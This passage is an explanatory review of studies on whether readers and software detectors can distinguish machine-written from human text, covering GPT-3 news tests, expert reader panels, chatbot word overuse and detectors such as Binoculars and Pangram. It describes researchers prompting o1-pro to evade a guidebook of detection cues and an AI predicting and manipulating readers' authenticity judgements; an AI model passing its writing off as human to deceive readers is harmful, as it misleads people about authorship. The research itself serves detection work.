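OpenAI also published the Cornell team's average credibility scores, out of 10, for the three model sizes. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. That small second gain was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model.

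Kreps and McCain write in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that people could point out grammatical or factual errors in a generated story and still conclude that it was authentic. The workers who found Grover's rewritten propaganda more trustworthy than the original were also rating their impression of a text rather than identifying its source. Kreps and colleagues conclude that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine-written from human-written text, but a question about credibility can't support a conclusion that strong.

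Participants also gave their opinions of North Korea before and after reading the story. Reading generated text did little to change policy views, while party loyalty affected which stories people found credible.

### OpenAI's news test of 2020

When OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they did ask readers whether a person or a machine had written the text. They took 25 headlines, with their subheadings, from the news site Newser. Under each one, a participant saw either the real article, which averaged 215 words, or a machine-written version of about 200. The researchers gave the models three earlier news articles as examples, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to treat the opening of a news story as a tweet and write replies to it. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones as the Cornell team had done.

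About 80 Americans took the quiz for each model. They chose from five answers ranging from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy here means the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses.

If the participants had clicked at random, every model's text would have looked undetectable. To rule that out, the researchers added a deliberately bad control, text from a small model with no headline or examples to work from and extra randomness in its word choice.

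| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% |
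| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3, full version | 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% |

Accuracy declined unevenly as the models grew. Readers did better on the 760-million-parameter model than on the one half its size, and accuracy barely moved between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. But the overall drop from 76% to 52% is far too large to be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the full model includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Participants also did worse on articles from larger models despite spending more time on them.

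A score of 50% does not mean that everyone shrugged. Fewer than 8% of the answers for the full GPT-3 were "I don't know". With equal numbers of human and machine texts,

accuracy = ½ × (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate)

This is 50% whenever readers suspect the journalists exactly as often as they suspect the machine. A reader who never suspects anything scores 50%, and so does one who suspects everything.

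OpenAI also tested longer articles, because Ippolito and colleagues had found that readers did better as they saw more of a text. OpenAI took 12 Reuters world news stories averaging 569 words, and GPT-3 wrote versions averaging 498. Readers' accuracy was 88% on the control and again 52% on GPT-3. GPT-2 was likely to drift off its subject eventually, but readers apparently could not reliably identify GPT-3's writing within 500 words. However, the test used only 12 stories, and the interval for GPT-3 ran from 48 to 57%.

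The article that fooled the most people was about the United Methodist Church splitting over gay marriage. Only 12% of definite answers about whether a person or a machine wrote it were correct. The article cites *The Washington Post*, gives a membership figure and includes some church history. In its account, a tenth of the members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church actually merged with the Methodists that year. Few readers would know this without looking it up.

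Only 61% of the readers who took a side correctly identified the easiest article as machine-written. It was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, who had promised to wear the same tuxedo to every awards show. In GPT-3's article, he wore a paper bag over his head on the red carpet, and the broadcaster Megyn Kelly told him three times in a row that he could change his mind. Such obvious repetition is an old fault of machine-written text.

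In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tested whether brief training helps people tell machine-written text from human writing. Untrained readers could not distinguish GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones better than chance. The researchers tried training readers with detailed instructions, annotated examples, and paired human and machine texts. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement was not statistically significant across the three kinds of text. The training method may have been the problem, since *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that people do learn from training with explicit feedback.

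### The cues that readers trust

Readers guessing at random would have been right about the Methodist article half the time. Their accuracy was only 12%, so they must have been reacting to something in it, and in the same way.

Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman looked for these shared reactions in a study published in 2023. They collected more than 100,000 short descriptions that people had written of themselves on the dating site OkCupid, the rental site Airbnb and the freelance marketplace Guru.com, and trained language models on them. They then drew 3,500 real descriptions at random and had the models write the same number. Each participant rated 16 texts, half of them machine-written, from "definitely AI" to "definitely human". Halfway through, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their ratings.

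Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) reports that readers distinguished machine from human writing with 50 to 52% accuracy, with no meaningful difference between the three sites. Readers tended to agree with one another, even when they were wrong. They took correct grammar, first-person pronouns, mentions of family and a chatty tone as signs of a human writer.

It is a reasonable theory, because a machine has no family. It fails because of how much a cue can tell anyone:

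odds of human after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | human) ÷ P(cue | machine)

A mention of family is evidence of a human writer only if people mention their families more often than the machine does. A model trained on thousands of real profiles has learned to mention a spouse and two children about as often as people do, so such a mention should barely change the reader's opinion. If the machine mentions family more often than people do, the mention is evidence of a machine writer.

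Shared mistakes also make readers predictable. A program can learn from enough past ratings which texts people will take for human, and then favour such texts. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman showed that an AI system could both predict and manipulate these judgements. Stanford HAI quotes Hancock as worrying about AI that seems "more human than human". Readers who guessed at random could not be manipulated this way, because their ratings would contain no pattern to learn.

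Accuracy can fall below 50% even when nobody has deliberately tuned the text. In two experiments with poetry, non-expert readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements. The shortfall is small, but over that many judgements it is not due to chance. Readers judged the AI's poems to be human-written more often than they did poems by well-known poets. They also rated the AI's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, which contributed to the mistake.

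Asking more people may not help either. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal blind test of eight stories with 964 voters. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the voters as a group were right about three stories, wrong about three and split on the other two. They also gave the AI's stories higher ratings on average. If each voter had judged independently with a 55% chance of being right, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. Eight stories are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and the voters chose to take part. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if readers share the same misleading cues, because adding more readers would then repeat the same error.

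### Experiments published in 2026

In the broadest recent test, readers did a little better than chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, gave 214 participants texts from a set of 500 in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. Participants were right around 59% of the time. The set suits the question because it is balanced and far larger than OpenAI's set of 25 headlines. The researchers collected 9,164 judgements and kept 7,943 after checking their quality. Removing careless answers is sensible but probably raised the score somewhat, so a typical person skimming a website may do worse.

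Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". A reader with 59% accuracy could, for example, correctly flag 55% of machine-written texts and wrongly flag 37% of human-written ones. Because of the base-rate problem, such a reader would be of little use where machine text is rare. If 1% of documents were machine-written, fewer than 2% of the documents the reader flagged would be machine-written.

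Participants identified structured and factual formats more easily than more complex genres, and some models more easily than others. Those who gave reasons for calling a text machine-written tended to pick monotony or a lack of coherence, but giving reasons hardly affected their accuracy. Practice improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2%. Kalashnikova and colleagues also ran two software detectors on the texts, which scored 88%, so the texts contained clues that most readers missed.

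In *A moral Turing test* (2026), on Google DeepMind's website, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They too did consistently better than chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%.

Loth and colleagues reached a much bleaker conclusion about news, that people "cannot reliably tell" human and machine texts apart. They report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, whose ratings on an authorship slider did not differ significantly between the two kinds of text. This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because about 98% of the texts were machine-written.

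If the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 of them concerned human writing. A comparison with a group that small would miss a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, and it would depend heavily on which few human articles the researchers included. They say the result holds for the human texts alone, but they had too few of those texts. The published counts are also inconsistent. Each participant supposedly judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements.

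The study is more informative about the machine texts. The average rating for each of the six models fell between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0 means certainly machine and 1 certainly human. Almost all the texts participants read were machine-written, but on average they did not lean towards rating them as machine-written. However, nobody had told them the proportions, and people who expect a mixture may stay near the middle of a slider. The researchers had also checked the generated texts for factual consistency, which removed one clue that a well-informed reader might have used.

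Loth and colleagues chose the lopsided design because they mainly wanted to compare models with one another. They found no significant difference between small open models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-4o, which suggests that leading companies' models are not the only ones that can produce convincing news. But GPT-4o, released in 2024, was among the newest models in the test, and the others included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

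People who said they were familiar with fake news did better, with a correlation of 0.35. Accuracy also seemed to improve over the first 15 to 20 texts and to decline after about 30. The evidence for the decline comes from a minority of participants, since three-quarters judged 22 texts or fewer. The improvement does not fit well with the negligible effect of practice in *TURING*.

Research on fiction drew the most publicity. *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, appeared in the Cambridge University Press journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. In its first study, each participant read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the actual author. People rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it, but they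 still preferred the AI's stories. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives the margin as 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, among 1,682 participants.

This study, like the Cornell surveys, examined how readers responded to the text. Two further studies tested detection. In these, 905 adults read one machine-written and one human-written story, and did no better than chance at guessing the source of each.

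*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, describes a study with a respectable 900 readers but only six stories, three written by humans and three that AI produced from those originals. Adding readers would make the results for these six stories more precise, but would not show whether they hold for other stories. Basing the AI versions on the originals also made the comparison harder than it might have been, because readers could not have recognized the AI versions by a weak plot.

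According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), only four in ten participants correctly identified the chatbot's stories. The Star does not explain how this figure was calculated, so it is unclear whether participants did better or worse than chance. If readers guessed at random on each of two stories separately, they would get both right 25% of the time, and 40% would be well above chance. If they knew that exactly one of the two was machine-written, they would guess correctly 50% of the time, and 40% would be below chance.

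Participants who said they knew a lot about AI were better at guessing whether a text was machine-written, while those who said they knew a lot about literature were not. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, takes this to mean that the differences are perceptible but people who read a lot don't generally notice them. That seems right, since recognizing good prose doesn't help much if the machine also writes well, although participants reported their own expertise.

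### Has readers' accuracy fallen since 2020?

Readers' accuracy fell most clearly in OpenAI's own test, from 76% on the smallest version of GPT-3 to 52% on the largest. That was already close to chance, so accuracy had little room to fall further. Readers scored at chance on GPT-3 text in 2021 and 50 to 52% on personal profiles in 2023. In 2026 they scored at chance on short stories but 59% on the mixed texts in *TURING*. The claim that detection keeps getting harder for ordinary readers therefore fits the period up to GPT-3 better than the years since.

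These figures also don't show that readers have improved. None of these experiments repeated an earlier one with newer models, and the way researchers run a test can matter as much as the model. In 2019, Ippolito and colleagues found that untrained online workers were about 50% accurate on text from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. A year later, OpenAI's participants were 68% accurate on text from a GPT-3 model of almost the same size. That gap of about 18 points is larger than any difference between the main results since 2020.

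Some recent text might be easier to recognise than GPT-3's, plausibly because it doesn't imitate a particular kind of human writing. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-3 imitate news articles, and Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman trained their models on real profiles. A chatbot with no such instructions writes in the style it acquired in post-training. Hancock suggested that developers could give AI a recognisable "accent", and post-training has to some extent done this by accident. The accent helps only readers who have seen it before, which would fit the better results of people who know AI. It would also mean that a group averaging near 50% can include some readers who do much better.

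Length has made surprisingly little difference. Readers judging GPT-3's text did no better with an extra 300 words, and readers of short stories still did no better than chance. A longer text helps when it contains more signs that the reader can recognise, but most readers looked for bad grammar, nonsense or a lack of warmth, which are rare in newer models' writing, whatever its length.

The research also lags behind the technology, because good experiments with readers take time to design, run and publish. The news study published in 2026 tested models that were already at least two years old. Better models could hardly push ordinary readers' accuracy much below chance just by writing well, since even perfect imitation would only reduce it to 50%. Accuracy falls further only if the text matches readers' mistaken expectations of human writing, as the poems did.

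## What experienced readers notice, and whether others can learn it

Some readers recognise machine-written text far more reliably than average accuracy rates near 50% suggest. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five people who regularly used chatbots for writing judge 300 articles, half of them machine-written. Most of the five were editors or writers by profession. The group's majority verdict was wrong about one article.

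### Five readers and 300 articles

The human articles were non-fiction from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and most had fewer than 1,000 words. A model wrote a counterpart to each article from its title, subtitle and approximate length. The readers did not see the titles. They labelled each article as human-written or machine-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

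The articles came in five batches of 60. GPT-4o wrote the machine half of the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine half of the second. In the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model. For the last batch, the researchers paid the five readers to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that someone using the guidebook would not recognize as machine-written. The table gives true-positive rates, with false-positive rates in brackets.

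| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro with guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
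| Majority | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Four inexperienced readers judged only the first batch. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.0, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

The five readers were much more reliable when they voted. On average, a single experienced reader caught 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If 1% of articles were machine-written, only about 14% of that reader's flags would be right. The majority vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, although with a sample that size its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%. The five noticed different things, so they seldom made the same mistake, unlike the voters in Mark Lawrence's story test.

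The researchers selected the readers for their ability. One person in a pilot study, who edited chatbot text every day, had scored almost perfectly, so the researchers tried out ten more freelancers with similar backgrounds. Five failed a short test of articles that most of the pilot readers had misjudged, and another scored below 90% on the full first batch. The remaining four joined the panel. The first batch therefore overstates how well such people do in general, and the four later batches, with new articles, are a fairer test. Most of the experienced candidates did not qualify, so frequent use does not guarantee skill. The kind of use may also matter, since one of the four inexperienced readers used chatbots daily, but not for writing.

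Readers who could detect one model's articles could not always detect another's. Reader 3 caught every Claude article, but only 16.7% of o1-pro's and none of those written with the guidebook. This reader had come to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of human writing, but o1-pro's articles contained them too. The other four readers caught 95% of o1-pro's articles on average, about the same as for GPT-4o. But all the models date from 2024, and five people are too few to show how often an experienced reader would miss a new model's text.

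This kind of checking is also expensive. The researchers paid each reader about $2.80 per article, so a verdict from all five cost around $14, far more than generating an article.

### What the five looked for

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the readers' explanations by topic. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The inexperienced readers considered some of the same features but often drew the wrong conclusion.

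| Feature | Experienced readers | Inexperienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial", suggest a machine | Any fancy or uncommon word suggests a machine |
| Grammar | Tidy grammar suggests a machine, small errors a person | Correct grammar suggests a person |
| Tone | Constant optimism suggests a machine | A neutral tone suggests a machine |

People in the 2023 study of dating and rental profiles also wrongly took correct grammar as a sign of a human writer. Professional journalists usually write correctly, but chatbots make even fewer mistakes.

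Experienced readers also recognised formulas. Chatbots often wrote "not only … but also", listed examples in threes, and closed with a vague, uplifting summary. The experts they quoted all sounded alike. They varied "says" with "notes" and "explains", where journalists repeated "says". One reader had learned to watch for invented names, and the name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

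Paraphrasing did not hide these habits. The readers mentioned typical chatbot vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, up from 70% for GPT-4o's ordinary ones, presumably because GPT-4o added more of it when paraphrasing. The guidebook worked better, with mentions of vocabulary in correct explanations falling from 57% for ordinary o1-pro articles to 42% with the guidebook. But o1-pro still used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." more often than journalists did.

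Vocabulary could mislead experienced readers too. When they wrongly flagged a human-written article as machine-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word such as "crucial" or "delve".

### Why chatbots have favourite words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 of these words in biomedical abstracts. They first looked for words that had become much more common since 2020 for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite about 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and kept only the words that were significantly more common in the rewrites than in the originals. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

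ChatGPT was probably not just copying words like "delve" from its training text, because they were far rarer in earlier abstracts, news and Wikipedia. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which these words were especially common, although their samples were small. Their finding counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of Nigerian workers who rated chatbot answers.

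That left post-training as a likely cause. In one part of post-training, raters compare possible answers, and the model is trained to write more like the ones they prefer. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a small Llama 3.2 model continue the same 9,853 abstracts before and after post-training. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words. "Nuanced" rose more than eightyfold, but the earlier version seems to have used it only once, so the exact increase is unreliable. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors did.

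The researchers then tested whether raters like such words. They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used. Participants chose between two abstracts on the same subject, one with more of these words than the other. After the researchers discarded careless answers, 4,039 choices remained, and participants had picked the abstract with more of the words in 52.4% of them.

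Such a slight preference can still change a model considerably. Llama 3's developers used a method called direct preference optimisation. In its idealised form, the odds of the model writing one text rather than another change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first text, and β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With p at 0.524 and β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6. The formula applies to whole texts, so it does not predict how much more often any single word will appear.

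Raters may skim unfamiliar material and take impressive words as a sign of quality. They also tend to be young, which might matter because most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots. The evidence that post-training is responsible is good but indirect, because the two Llama versions differed in more than the raters' feedback. Juzek and Ward also cite research in which small preferences for features such as bold type and emoji had large effects on a model. Neat lists and cheerful endings may have a similar origin, but Juzek and Ward tested only words.

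### The rise and fall of "delve"

In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overused, and scientists soon used some of them less. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" began to appear less often that April, while "significant", a common word that few people would suspect, kept becoming more frequent.

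Geng and Trotta argue that authors were responsible for the decline. They reject another team's explanation, that GPT-4o caused it, because OpenAI did not release that model until May. A user can also reduce the use of these words with a single instruction. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use four of them while revising abstracts, it used them less often but did not stop.

The authors' reaction explains the start of the decline better, but newer models may have prolonged it. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to both. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers and found that "delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Of the 14,484 words they tracked, 71 followed this pattern. Another 796 rose significantly after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish",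 and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen".

A word that chatbots favour becomes a weaker clue if people adopt it. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) suggests that some authors use words such as "underscore" because they have seen them so often in chatbot answers or other papers. Several of these words together are better evidence than one. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" within papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. Even so, a list of such words from early 2024 is now partly out of date, though people who work with chatbots every week have a chance to notice the changes.

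### Detection in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested how well 19 language-technology researchers could detect machine-written text in their native languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6% across nine languages and 16 collections of text. They scored 100% on Russian news but only 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects. Wang, Xing and colleagues attribute the low scores to the large amount of Wikipedia text in models' training data and to how little tweets give a reader to go on.

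In most of the tests, participants saw a human text and a machine text side by side and picked the human one. This is easier than judging a text alone, because a reader only has to decide which of the two seems more human. A standard psychological model of such choices relates the two kinds of accuracy:

accuracy on single texts = Φ(z / √2)

Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability, and z is the position for the accuracy on pairs. By this formula, 87.6% on pairs is equivalent to about 79% on single texts. Most collections also had only one participant, so it is hard to separate the difficulty of the text from that person's skill.

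Participants found that human texts had more names, dates and figures than machine texts, which stayed general. The machine texts also lacked regional, cultural and religious detail, and varied less in length, structure and emotion. Some models used bullet points where a person would write plain paragraphs, or put Chinese or Korean words in Japanese answers.

The participants then wrote new prompts that asked for the missing qualities, and the same models generated new texts. In a survey covering six collections, participants thought the new versions closed the gap fully or partly in about half the cases. When Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on 13 collections, average accuracy was 72.5%. The new Kazakh articles had more names and dates but still little cultural detail. The Arabic tweets expressed everyday feelings but ended with irrelevant hashtags. Chinese student essays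 still followed the sequence "firstly, then, moreover, finally".

The guidebook in the American experiment seems to have achieved much less, but this compares individuals with a majority vote. Individually, the experiment's five readers caught an average of 93% of GPT-4o's articles and 74% of those o1-pro wrote with the guidebook. Nearly all of that drop came from Reader 3, whom the other four outvoted.

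### Teaching the skill

Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), tried using a game to teach people to spot machine-written text. In the autumn of 2021, students on an artificial intelligence course read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing, and most switched partway to a continuation by GPT-2 or a similar model. The students had to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for stopping at the right sentence, one fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping early.

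Over 21,646 rounds, players found the exact place 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Some players were much better than others. One group earned course credit just for taking part and did not improve with practice. The other group earned credit according to its score and received a detailed guide to the models' mistakes. Its scores rose with practice (a correlation of 0.53).

Players in both groups saw the correct answer after every round, so feedback alone did not help the students whose scores did not matter. The second group had both the guide and a reward, so we can't tell which one worked. In an exit survey, having read the guide predicted a player's score better than any other answer, but keen students may have been more likely to read it.

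Much of what the players learned would be of little use today. Their most reliable reasons for suspecting a machine were failures of common sense and irrelevant sentences, and good models now make far fewer such mistakes. Bad grammar was their least reliable reason.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, published in 2025, tested feedback on its own with a newer model. GPT-4o continued Czech texts of many kinds, and 254 Czech speakers compared its continuations with the real ones. Each person judged 17 pairs of roughly 100-word extracts. Participants who learned the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled over the session for participants given feedback, but did not improve with practice for the others.

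Feedback made participants less likely to assume that a person had written the more readable text in a pair. This assumption misled them because they found the machine's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback also made their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Participants who received it were usually right when they felt surest, whereas those who didn't did worst when they felt surest, scoring below 50%.

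A gain of ten points in one short session is encouraging, especially with extracts this brief. But all the machine text came from one model with one prompt, so participants may have learned patterns in GPT-4o's Czech rather than a skill that would work on another model. They also took no later test to show whether the gain lasted.

### How some readers excel while most guess

The Czech experiment also found that people who used AI more often were no better at recognising AI-written text. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the two studies measured different kinds of experience. The Czech participants, mostly students and recent graduates, reported how often they used language models for any purpose, which could include asking for recipes every day without ever studying the prose. The five readers in the American experiment worked with text professionally and had passed a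 test of their ability to recognise AI writing.

The texts differed as well. GPT-4o had 500 words of a Czech author's work to imitate, and participants saw about 100 words of the result. Readers in the American experiment saw whole articles, which were long enough to include a model's typical uplifting conclusion. The models in the first four batches had only a title, a subtitle and brief instructions, so they mostly wrote in their usual style, unlike the models in several of the experiments where readers scored near chance.

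Averages can also hide a skilled minority. If one reader in five were 95% accurate and the other four guessed, the group would score

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

That happens to match the 59% average in *TURING*, the 2026 test with 214 participants. The match does not prove that the group had this make-up, because the average would be the same if everyone had scored 59%. But a low public average is compatible with near-perfect scores from a few people whom researchers chose for their skill at the task.

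## How well software detects machine-written text now

The five experienced readers in the American experiment were almost perfect as a group at detecting machine-written text, but having all five judge an article cost about $14. The best software now comes close to that accuracy for 3 to 40 cents an article, as long as a machine wrote the whole text and nobody has disguised it. Other detectors are much worse, and all of them have a bad reputation because of the tools of 2023.

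### Scoring a text with a language model's probabilities

GLTR, a 2019 tool, coloured each word by its rank in a language model's predictions and left the judgement to the reader. Later detectors turn the same kind of information into a score. The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Low perplexity counts as a sign of machine writing, but the detector has only the text, not the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for an article about a beekeeper on Mars, the article will contain many words that are improbable without the prompt, so its perplexity may be high even though a machine wrote it.

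Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by running the text through two closely related language models. The software measures how surprising the actual tokens are to the first model. It also measures how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second, averaged over every token the first model might have chosen. The score is the first quantity divided by the second:

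B = Σᵢ ln P₁(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ P₁(v) ln P₂(v)

P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities, xᵢ is the token at position i, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. In the five-token example used earlier for decoding, the expected surprise is 1.33 if both models give the same probabilities. If the text continues with token A, which has probability 0.50, the actual surprise is 0.69 and the ratio is 0.52. If it continues with token D, which has probability 0.10, the ratio is 1.73. An odd subject raises both the actual and the expected surprise, so the ratio can stay low when a machine wrote the text. The software flags texts whose overall ratio falls below a threshold.

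Fast-DetectGPT similarly compares the probability of the text's tokens with that of other tokens a model might have picked at the same positions. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies across the text.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT need no training on examples of machine writing, but their scoring models have to predict the generator's choices fairly well. Binoculars normally uses two small models from 2023. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* reproduces a test in which Binoculars caught 94.4% of ordinary machine text. Wizwand's leaderboard *AI Text Detection on Vanilla Generations 1.0 (test)* lists much lower rates for Binoculars on newer models: 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% for GPT-5. It gives Fast-DetectGPT scores of 99, 42 and 4 on the same three. A leaderboard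 is weak evidence, but a decline would make sense if post-training has made newer models' writing harder for a small, older model to predict.

### Training a classifier on pairs

Pangram, a detector from Pangram Labs, learns from examples instead. The company starts with a human text, such as a hotel review, and has a language model write another of about the same length on the same subject. A neural network then learns to tell the human texts from the machine-written ones. The pairing stops the network from relying on differences in subject or genre.

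Pangram next runs the network over a large amount of human writing and collects the texts it wrongly flags as machine-written. It adds these texts and new machine-written counterparts to the training examples, then retrains the network. Epoch AI notes that Pangram credits this step, called hard-negative mining, with pushing its false-positive rate towards zero. Another commercial detector, Originality.ai, is also a trained classifier.

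### Asking a general-purpose model

The third method is to show a text to a chatbot's underlying model and ask who wrote it. Researchers used to dismiss this, with good reason. *AI Has an Eye for AI*, by n8programs, reports a small test of 100 examples in which GPT-4 was right 52% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time. By early 2026, the newest GPT and Claude models were right more than 90% of the time.

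In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured the same improvement on a larger scale. They tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They gave each model one document and no web access, and asked it to list telling features with quotations, weigh them, name the decisive ones, and estimate what share of the prose a machine had written. They counted an estimate of at least 0.5 as a verdict of "machine".

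On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o labelled the prose correctly 55% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 reached 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. These figures are averages across four kinds of document, including human work that a model had rewritten. On the simpler cases, Fable 5.2 recognised every fully human text and 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones.

GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on prose was 89.8% with the elaborate prompt and 88.3% with a bare question, so the prompt made only a small difference. Accuracy closely tracked a model's general ability. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models also benefit from having read far more machine writing, which by one estimate made up 31% of filtered web text from August 2026.

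### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier and the non-native writers

In January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published a free classifier for machine-written text. The company reported that it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong if half of the documents were machine-written, and about 97% would be wrong if only 1% were. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

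Also in 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English, written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they flagged hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that OpenAI later held back another detection tool, partly out of concern for students writing in a second language.

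The likely cause was the essays' low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. When the Stanford researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the 91 essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 12%.

Later results are much better, though some come from the companies themselves. Pangram reports flagging eight of 25,021 texts by non-native writers (0.032%), and gives GPTZero's published rate as one of 91 (1.1%). Desai and colleagues measured false positives on human writing from collections that include 657 essays by English learners. Pangram flagged none of the human texts, and the best general-purpose model flagged one. Even zero errors in 657 essays would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, but that is far below 61%. These results may not apply to detectors that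 nobody has tested in this way, particularly any that still depend on perplexity alone.

### Four detectors and a tolerable error rate

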